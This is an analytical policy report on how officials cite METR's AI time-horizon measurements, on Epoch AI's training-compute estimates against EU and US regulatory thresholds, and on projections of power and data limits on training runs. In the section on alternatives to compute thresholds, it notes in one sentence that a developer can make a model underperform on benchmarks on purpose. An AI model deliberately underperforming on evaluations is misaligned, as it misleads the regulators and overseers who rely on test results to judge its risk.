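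Both slips understate the change. The seven-month average includes the fast recent years, so progress before 2023 was presumably slower. Breeden argued that central banks should prepare for more technological surprises, and that authorities should expect a higher chance of disruption at several firms at once. Her conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, and a doubling time of three months would have strengthened it.

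In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also described METR's chart. It wrote that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with about 50% success had doubled every seven months for six years. The ITU correctly explained that length means how long the tasks take people, but didn't mention that they were mostly software tasks. It projected that AI would handle four-hour tasks by 2027. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed four hours by January 2026.

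Ministers can also use a trend without giving any number. On 26 January 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords on behalf of the UK government that, according to AISI, AI capabilities had risen sharply in a year and a half and were "almost certain" to keep growing. Her answer, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), gave no doubling time and did not mention METR. A statement this general won't be out of date in a month, but peers have no figure to check.

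### Human time and running time

To state a time horizon correctly, an official has to specify whose time it measures, how often the AI succeeds and what kind of task it is doing. The documents above include different parts of this information.

| Document | Whose time | Success rate | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, submission to the US government | Human expert's | "A given level of reliability" | Not stated |
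| ITU, annual report | Human's | About 50% | Not stated |
| Bengio and colleagues, key developments | Human programmer's | "Reliably" | Coding |
| Bengio and colleagues, section on 2030 | Human expert's | 80% | Software |
| AISI, post on cyber horizons | Human expert's | 80% | Cyber tasks like its own |
| Breeden, speech | Not stated | Not stated | Software |

Journalists and executives made some cruder mistakes than any in the table, but a handful of documents is too small a sample to show whether officials misread the figure less often than either group.

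One of the METR paper's main authors listed the common misreadings in a note that METR published in January 2026. The first is taking a time horizon to mean how long an AI can work independently, when it means how much human labour the AI can replace.

Help Net Security came close to this misreading when it wrote that AISI estimates "how long AI systems can complete cybersecurity tasks autonomously". Warner, the chief executive of the AI company Faculty, writes in *Like Covid, we ignore AI exponentials at our peril* that METR tests AI "on how long it takes to complete tasks compared to humans", which would be a measure of speed. In its submission, METR called its result evidence of "long-duration autonomous work", which could also mislead readers.

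Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time at METR's tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Officials who read the 12 hours as the model's running time overestimate how long it can keep working and underestimate its speed. Underestimating its speed could be the worse error for a regulator, who may count on having 12 hours to notice and stop an attack that an agent could finish much sooner.

### Success rates and reliability

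A government department cannot assume that an AI with a two-hour horizon can handle every task of under two hours. The METR author notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. Putting 98% into METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about one minute, compared with 12 hours at 50%.

Nobody should quote that minute as a measurement, though, because a curve with a single slope cannot fit very high success rates separately. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, and its current suite has 228 tasks altogether. Almost all the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% and every model's measured horizon would be zero.

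BISI's phrase "can now autonomously complete" and the International AI Safety Report's "reliably" both overstate capability for this reason. Stating the success percentage would correct this. Officials should also not assume that doubling the horizon halves the work left for people. According to the METR author, an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more human labour to fix.

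### Software tasks and all other work

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, although it explains that METR tests software tasks. Warner writes that "AI capabilities have doubled". Official sources have made milder versions of the same mistake. Breeden inferred an exponential increase in "capability" from the length of software tasks, and the ITU used METR's chart to support a claim about planning abilities.

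AISI also leaves out task length in the summary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which makes the claim that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months" hard to interpret. The same summary reports that models now complete 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024, but a 50% success rate can double only once before it reaches 100%.

The doubling in task length that METR reports applies to software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. Extending it to all work usually overstates capability, sometimes enormously. The METR author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, the time a task takes a human doesn't always predict how hard a model will find it. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, and found no correlation between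 a job's price and the models' success rate. Price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours, and the METR author still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

The scoring method also matters. METR found in follow-up work that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when a program checks it. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025), published six weeks after METR's announcement, makes the related point that an hour-long horizon doesn't mean AI can do most of the work that takes people an hour. Ho, who works at Epoch AI, later joined the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, which may help explain why the report's section on future capabilities has so many qualifications.

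### Estimates without their range

AISI's post is the only official document in the table that discusses the uncertainty around its horizon estimates at any length. METR's intervals have typically run from half the central estimate to twice it, and are wider for recent models. For Opus 4.5, an official could say "about five hours, but possibly as little as two or as much as 20". Leaving out the range makes the figure look more precise than it is, but doesn't consistently overstate or understate capability.

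The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 is about 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings, which is about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. An official therefore cannot tell from a single model's horizon whether AI is a few months ahead of or behind a forecast. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, the METR author sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

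### Extending the trend to months and years

METR's own submission made the boldest projection of any official or semi-official document covered here, that AI would be able to do month-long tasks within five years. The January note's author still defends the calculation behind it, and considers the paper's most important results to be the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projected date of 2030 for reaching tasks that take one working month.

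Officials can cite that date if they also state its conditions. If the trend continues, AI in 2030 will succeed about half the time at METR-style software tasks that take a person 167 hours. That wouldn't mean AI could replace an employee for a month, since most human projects of that length involve working with other people and none of METR's tasks do. For the same reason, the METR author says there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or doing the whole job independently.

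Projections can also be too low. In the nine months after METR's paper, horizons grew about sixfold, equivalent to a doubling every three and a half months. Five doublings from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Opus 4.5 on its newer suite would reach a working month. That would take about two years and eight months at METR's long-run rate and less than 15 months at its rate since 2024. An official who gives a date should therefore also give the doubling time used and the years it comes from.

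The projections become much less certain when people use the trend to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about Time Horizon 1.1, calls the faster recent rate "suggestive of short (median 3-year) timelines to AGI". The METR author thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AGI would have an infinite horizon, but there is little data on how much faster. In a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures group, changing only the assumption about faster-than-exponential growth moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

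## Epoch AI's training-compute data and the legal thresholds for AI models

METR can measure an AI model's time horizon only after a company has trained the model, so time horizons are of little use for deciding which models a law should cover. Developers can work out training compute in advance, and both the European Union and the United States used it to set thresholds above which extra duties would apply to a developer. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, above which companies had to report to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

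A developer whose model is above the EU threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

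Because developers often keep their totals private, outsiders who want to know which models are above a line rely mostly on Epoch AI's estimates.

### Two estimates of one model

If a developer reports a total, Epoch copies it into the database. If not, its staff prefer to count the operations, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. For most language models the formula is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in training, including repeats. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* is the number used per token.

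Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A simple formula estimates training compute as six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts. That calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula works well for this model.

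The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = n \times s \times t \times u$$

Here *n* is the number of chips, *s* is each chip's peak speed, *t* is the training time in seconds and *u* is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which can each do about 10^15 operations per second. If Meta had disclosed nothing else, we could still estimate the compute from the usual values that Erben and colleagues give for large training runs, two to four months and 20% to 60% utilisation. These values give the following range.

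| Method and assumptions | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Operations: 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware: 60 days at 20% utilisation | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware: 90 days at 40% utilisation | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware: 120 days at 60% utilisation | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

The highest hardware estimate is six times the lowest, although all three are based on the same chips. Llama is above the EU threshold in every row, and in the last row it would also have reached the US threshold.

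The two methods agree much better when developers disclose the inputs to both. For 23 such models in Epoch's database, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which they say reduces the difference to about 1.18. This reduction doesn't show that the mean is more accurate, because the geometric mean always differs from each estimate by the square root of the factor between them. The true total could still be higher or lower than both estimates.

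For some closed models, outsiders know neither the size nor the hardware, but Epoch can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Its staff use models with known compute to fit a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark, then read off the compute that would normally produce the closed model's scores. This only works if capability follows compute, which critics of the thresholds dispute. A regulator who relied on such an estimate would in effect be regulating by benchmark score. Epoch warns researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

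### Confidence labels at a legal line

Epoch gives each entry one of three confidence labels. Since June 2024 it has defined them as 90% confidence intervals, according to its *Changelog*. The last column below is calculated from those intervals.

| Label | Width of the interval | Lowest estimate whose whole interval is above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 |
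| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

An estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't establish that a model is above the EU threshold, even if the estimate has Epoch AI's highest confidence label. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry because the compute estimate depends on secondhand reports of the training time and hardware. Each label also covers the model's size and training data, and Epoch AI sets it by the least certain of these values, so a compute figure can be more reliable than its label suggests. The labels are a good reason to trust the database, but an official who copies only the number leaves them out.

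### Which models get into the database

A model can enter Epoch AI's database if it learned from data, someone actually trained it, and reliable documents describe it. Epoch bases much of its trend work on a smaller set of models it calls notable, which made up 1,128 of the 3,731 models in a June 2026 copy of its documentation.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* defines a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, or the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 prices or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Epoch's staff can add models for historical significance or at their own discretion. In July 2026 the database's main page still gave the older threshold of 1,000 citations, so anyone comparing counts from different years should first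 check which threshold applied.

These criteria suit a history of AI but leave gaps for a regulator. A model that a company never announces doesn't appear. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Small models are especially likely to be missing from the notable set. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

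Many entries also lack a compute figure. Only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had one. Estimates are missing for closed frontier models from 2026, which are the models regulators most want to know about.

### Growth in compute and cost, and the fall in prices

Journalists and officials often quote Epoch AI's growth rates without looking at the database. To estimate how fast training compute grows, Epoch typically keeps only the models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of that compute. When it compared China with the rest of the world, Epoch also looked for dates when the growth rate changed.

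| Quantity | Change per year | Time to double or halve | Period of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 4 to 5 times higher | 5 to 6 months | 2018 to 2024 |
| Cost of training a leading model | About 2.4 times higher | 9 to 10 months | 2016 to 2024 |
| Price of running a model with a given benchmark score | 9 to 900 times lower, median 50 | About 2 months at the median | Up to early 2025 |

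Cost has grown more slowly than compute because each operation has become cheaper. Epoch's figures for annual cost growth measure different things. The cost of a training run grows by a factor of 2.4, while Epoch's forecast of model counts uses a factor of about three for the purchase price of the computing cluster behind the largest run. *Data on AI Models* gives a factor of two to three for AI development budgets.

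The range for prices is wide because Epoch calculated a separate trend for each benchmark and level of performance. An official who cites 900 is citing the most extreme of these trends. The median applies to last year's level of performance, and many customers move to a newer model, so their bills don't necessarily fall to a fiftieth of last year's.

None of these rates covers 2026. The database's front page still listed growth in training compute at around four times a year in September 2025, and quoting these figures a year later assumes that the trends have continued. They may have, but the compute trend in particular has become harder to check. If the largest closed models have no estimates, the fitted line can flatten while real training runs keep growing.

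### The study for the European Commission

Training Compute Thresholds is one of the six external studies the Joint Research Centre assembled. One of its four authors, Jaime Sevilla, is a founder of Epoch, and the study uses Epoch's data for its growth rates, comparison of estimation methods and forecast of model counts. Like the AI Index, it is therefore not an independent check on Epoch's figures. The study states that its content is the authors' opinion and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

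Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would rather regulators focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Whether this recommendation is right depends on what the threshold is for. Training methods become more efficient every year, so developers need less compute to reach a given capability. A threshold meant to catch every model as capable as the best of 2023 should therefore fall over time, while one meant to catch the leading models of the day should rise. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which favours a rising threshold. But a model doesn't become safer because a competitor has built a larger one, and Erben and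 colleagues concede that the relationship between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood. They argue that society may eventually adapt to a capability, for example by using other AI models for defence.

A higher threshold would also go out of date quickly. Epoch estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6 times a year, so raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would offset about 18 months of growth.

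The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and has a duty to amend it as technology develops. An internal note included a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 in September. The July 2026 amendments to the Act delayed many rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the timetable for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*).

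### What counts as training compute

Epoch AI's figure differs slightly from the legal one. The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release. Epoch AI counts compute from the main training phase and from any earlier model the developer built on, but records fine-tuning, a later and usually smaller round of training, in a separate column.

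Erben and colleagues suggest counting any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model as it learns. They would exclude abandoned experiments and any synthetic data (training material written by another model) that developers could reuse elsewhere. They acknowledge that the recital lists generating synthetic data among the activities that improve a model. Their definition seems narrower than the law's on this point, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

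The choice can greatly change a total. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so leaving out the compute used to play the games would remove more than 99% of the total. Go programs aren't general-purpose models, but developers have begun to train language models in a similar way, by having them generate many attempts at a problem and learn from the results.

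Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. They chose 20% by rounding up the 1.18 from their geometric mean, so this limit is based on the square root of an average disagreement between two methods. A regulator could reasonably choose 20%, but only for convenience.

### How many models will cross each line

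The more models exceed a threshold, the more work a regulator has. Erben and colleagues forecast how many would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their confidence intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models. A small office could oversee 25 models but not 2,007, so the forecast is too wide to show how large an office a regulator would need. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the following months.

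Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin. A unit of that size could examine 10 or 20 models a year in some depth, but if it had to cover many more, it could only check paperwork.

In May 2025, Epoch AI published its own forecast of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP and other thresholds. It first projects the largest training run of each year from investment, the price of computing power and the length of training. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one roughly as they were between 2010 and 2024, adjusting for how many developers stay close to the leader. Finally, it samples future models from this distribution and counts those above each threshold. The first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was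 Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The scenarios are based partly on judgement. Epoch compared them with guesses by 13 of its staff, and lowered the investment figures when an early version implied implausibly high electricity demand in 2030. It discloses both steps, and users can easily change the assumptions in its online tool.

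Even in the median scenario, the study's recommended threshold would be too low almost as soon as the Commission adopted it, unless the twice-yearly reviews led to changes. The number of models above 10^26 rises from about 10 by 2026 to about 30 by the start of 2027. That is roughly 20 new models in a year, the most that Erben and colleagues want regulators to focus on. From 2027 to 2030, the average would be nearly 70 new models a year.

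These numbers are also too low for legal purposes. Epoch counts only publicly known, notable models, and it treats a base model and its later versions as one. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, count as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that treats R1 as a new model would have more models to regulate than Epoch forecasts.

### Objections to compute thresholds

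Erben and colleagues respond to several criticisms that the researcher Sara Hooker made in 2024, including that compute no longer predicts capability well, since small models often beat larger ones. A later example is GPT-5, which Epoch concluded in September 2025 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Post-training can have large effects with little compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics with about 2% more training compute.

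They reply that the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold, and that large training runs still produce the most advanced systems. This is a fairly good answer, because a threshold only has to put GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 on the correct side, not rank them correctly, and a high score in school mathematics doesn't make a small model dangerous. But the same reply weakens the case for a threshold of 10^26, because the higher the threshold, the more often the Commission will have to designate models individually, which takes more staff time than applying a number.

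Their answer on inference, the computing that a model does when people use it, is less convincing. A model can often solve harder problems if it spends more time on each one, and the training total doesn't include that extra computing. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of thresholds for developers because it happens downstream. But the companies that train the leading models also run them for customers and decide how much time the models can spend on a problem. Leaving inference out of the total will matter more as inference gets cheaper. The best reason for keeping the threshold anyway is that a regulator can apply it before release, when nobody knows how customers will use the model.

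Hooker also points out that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their reasoning, and propose the top 10 to 20 models as a more principled target. They base that number on how many models a regulator can handle rather than on evidence about risk. Capacity is still a reasonable basis for a filter, and tax authorities also choose whom to audit partly by how many auditors they have.

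Training compute is also hard to measure, particularly with new kinds of hardware and arithmetic. Some experimental models use one-bit numbers, which need far less energy per operation. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the standard formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model, a 38-fold reduction. Epoch AI does not adjust for numerical precision, so a one-bit training run that it records as 10^26 FLOP could be 2.6 × 10^24 by the study's method, well below the EU line. The study's factor is doubtful because it comes from energy savings, while the Act counts operations. For ordinary models, Erben and colleagues are right that errors of a factor of two matter little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, except for models close to a threshold.

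A threshold is only useful if regulators can find out who has crossed it, but companies don't have to give Epoch data, and Epoch can't inspect their records. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission even if their model is missing from Epoch's database. Epoch's data can still help the Commission notice a prominent model whose developer has not notified it.

Checking the totals that developers report is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimation methods as evidence of non-compliance. This would catch only crude cheating, because a company could report a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP as 9 × 10^24 and stay well within the margin. They therefore also suggest protecting whistleblowers and asking cloud companies for usage records, although about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. For large computing clusters, they point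 to the reporting rule in Biden's order as a model. They describe the rule in the present tense, although Trump had revoked it nine months before their study was published in October 2025.

The alternatives to compute have their own problems. A threshold based on cost would need adjusting as computing gets cheaper, and regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments. The EU's current compute threshold corresponds to about $7 million. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but Erben and colleagues defend it only as an easy way to decide which models to examine first, and a rough estimate is often enough for that purpose.

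## Epoch AI's projections of power, data and cost limits in energy policy

Training compute matters to energy ministries as well as to AI regulators, because the chips used in training need electricity. Epoch AI has used its database to estimate how much electricity they might need by 2030, and whether a shortage of power, chips or text would stop training runs from growing before then. RAND and the electricity industry have made similar projections. Most of these figures describe what a trend would require if it continued, but some readers have taken them for forecasts.

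### Four limits on the largest training run

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. That rate would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Epoch calculated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow.

| Limit | Epoch's estimate for 2030 | Largest training run |
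|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW for one company's run, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Latency | Delays of at least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer of the model | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

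The ranges are 80% confidence intervals, and Epoch acknowledges that some of the inputs are its staff's own guesses.

The range for data is the widest, partly because of how Epoch converts text into compute. It assumes that developers use 20 tokens for each parameter, a ratio that DeepMind researchers found gives the best model for a given amount of compute. With *D* tokens and *N* = *D*/20 parameters, the formula 6*ND* gives training compute of 0.3*D*², so ten times as much text allows a run 100 times as large. Epoch also had to guess how many tokens an image or a second of video is worth, and its guesses run from 2 to 290.

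Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. A model learns from its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch has to pass through every layer of the model and back. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so at some size a nine-month training run is too short to process all the batches, however many chips the developer buys. Making the batches larger helps only up to a point.

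Epoch concluded that power would probably limit training runs first, followed by chips, but that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely still be possible. It also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, which depends on a few companies and highly specialised factories. The United States had added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010.

### From operations to gigawatts

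The power calculation starts from the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year for six years, the result is roughly 5,000 times larger, or 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The power needed for such a run is:

$$P = \frac{C}{s \times u \times t} \times \frac{w}{e}$$

The first fraction is the hardware formula for training compute, rearranged to give the number of chips. The second is the power per chip, where *w* is the power an H100 needs today and *e* is the expected improvement in energy efficiency by 2030.

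An H100 can do 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its speed with the 16-bit numbers Meta used. Epoch assumes 40% utilisation. Training runs had been getting 20% longer every year, so Epoch expects a run in 2030 to take 216 days, three times Llama's 72. On these assumptions, the run would need about 13 million H100s.

An H100 chip draws 700 watts. Epoch multiplies this by 1.96 for the rest of the server and the network, then by 1.2 for cooling and power distribution, and rounds the result to 1,700 watts. Thirteen million H100s would therefore need about 23 GW. Chips in 2030 should do about four times as much computing per watt, which brings the total down to just under 6 GW. Epoch gets the same answer by scaling up from Llama's cluster, which needed 27 MW. A run that is 5,000 times larger and 24 times more efficient needs about 200 times as much power.

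For comparison, US data centres together drew about 20 GW on average in 2024, and a large aluminium smelter draws up to about 1 GW.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If compute grew threefold a year instead of 4.1-fold, the run in 2030 would need only about 0.8 GW, less than the 0.96 GW that Amazon had already contracted from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The power needed also depends on the length of training. If runs stayed at 72 days, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need 17 GW. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that longer training had contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and that compute might grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stopped getting longer. Developers could instead make up the difference with more chips. An energy planner would want to know which to expect, because slower growth in compute would reduce the demand for power, while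 using more chips would increase it.

### Supply and cost

To find out whether a company could get 6 GW, Epoch AI projected the capacity of all US data centres and subtracted what non-AI uses would need. In its projection, total capacity grows 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Demand from ordinary internet services and cloud computing grows 8% a year, from 37 GW to 60 GW. That leaves 30 GW for AI. Epoch guessed that the largest company would have a third of this and could devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives 8 GW.

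The estimate subtracts one large number from another, so it is sensitive to both. If total capacity grew 10% a year, the bottom of Epoch's range, the largest run would get about 3 GW.

The growth rates also came from the electricity industry. Epoch took them from the plans of two Virginia utilities, a Goldman Sachs projection and a scenario by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for power companies. These were mostly forecasts of demand, and Epoch used them as a cautious estimate of supply. A utility that cited the 8 GW as evidence of high demand would partly be citing its own industry's forecasts.

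In this analysis, cost is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Building new gas plants with carbon capture would cost a company about $4,000 for each $30,000 H100, and running them would cost another $2,000, which together add 20% to the price of the hardware. That share rises to 40% by 2030 because computing per dollar is growing faster than computing per watt. Delays in permits and equipment are harder to solve with money. US transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete, and new power plants had recently been waiting an average of five years for a grid connection.

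The cluster for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch thought it plausible that investors would pay, but did not analyze the question. It therefore found that such a run is feasible, but a utility deciding whether to build a power station also needs to know whether anyone will pay for the run.

### How the date for running out of text moved

Epoch's data forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened. In the 2022 version, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were about 9 trillion words (range 4.6 to 17 trillion) of high-quality text, which they defined as books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. The largest training datasets had about 2 trillion words and had been doubling about every 16 months.

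The post that Villalobos and colleagues published with the paper gives median dates of early and mid-2024, depending on the method, and 90% intervals that end in 2025. The well-known date, "before 2026", was therefore not their central estimate.

Epoch AI correctly projected how fast datasets would grow, but its estimate of the stock of high-quality text was far too low. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the entire stock Epoch had estimated, and high-quality text did not run out.

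In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the stock of training text from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They cited newer research showing that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, which made the stock about five times larger. They also cited developers' finding that models could be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five. Together these changes account for a 10- to 25-fold increase, most of the 30-fold rise in the estimate.

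The median date moved from 2024 to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A 30-fold increase in the stock delayed the date by only about four years because datasets grow exponentially. The date also depends on how developers train their models. A company that expects many customers may train a smaller model on more text because the finished model costs less to run. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as is optimal for training, the stock would last until 2027. At 100 times, it would have lasted until 2025. Meta had used ten times the optimal ratio for one version of Llama 3.

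Running out of text would not necessarily stop training runs from growing. In 2022 Villalobos et al. polled some of their colleagues and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. The 2024 paper is similarly optimistic that developers will find substitutes, such as text written by other models. The 20% estimate is more useful to policymakers than the projected date for running out of text, which was the focus of the April 2024 headlines about the Stanford study.

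### Projections for the electricity industry

EPRI studied AI's power needs with Epoch AI in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). According to Epoch AI, the study projected that the largest training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW, and that the power used for such runs would grow 2.2-fold a year. It also projected AI's total power needs in the United States, including the power for running finished models, which S&P Global reported as 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030. Even the 5 GW is an estimate, because a data centre's meter doesn't show how much of the electricity went to AI.

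RAND (2025) got much higher figures by extrapolating the supply of AI chips. It projected that AI data centres worldwide could need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. It also projected that training might require 1 GW at a single site by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, figures that appear in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

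The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are governments, projected in the central scenario of *Energy and AI* that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, for AI and all other purposes. EPRI has since changed its method. According to its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), EPRI bases its projections on a count of the data centres that companies are building or planning, and assumes that some of them open by 2030.

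| Projection | What it covers | Figure for 2030 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | One training run | 6 GW | Training compute grows about fourfold a year |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | One training run | 4 to 16 GW | Training power keeps growing at about its past rate |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | All AI in the US | Over 50 GW | AI capacity keeps growing, half of it in the US |
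| RAND, 2025 | All AI worldwide | 327 GW | Chip supply keeps growing exponentially |
| IEA, 2025 | All data centres worldwide | 945 TWh, or 108 GW on average | Central scenario |
| EPRI, 2026 | All data centres in the US | 9% to 17% of US electricity | A given share of planned projects opens |

RAND and Epoch agree fairly well on how much power the largest single site will need, but this is weak confirmation because both extrapolated the growth of training compute. They disagree about the worldwide total. If the US has half of the world's AI capacity, the projection by EPRI and Epoch implies a total of about 100 GW in 2030, less than a third of RAND's figure.

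Most of that gap opens by 2027. RAND's total grows about 1.7-fold a year between 2027 and 2030, not much faster than EPRI and Epoch's figure, which grows 1.6-fold a year from 5 GW to 50 GW. But at 1.6-fold growth, AI would need about 25 GW worldwide in 2027, compared with RAND's 68 GW. Governments will therefore be able to tell which projection is closer before 2030.

RAND's figure is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's. Data centres use roughly half of their rated capacity on average, so 327 GW of AI capacity would consume about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year, about 50% more than the IEA expects all data centres to use.

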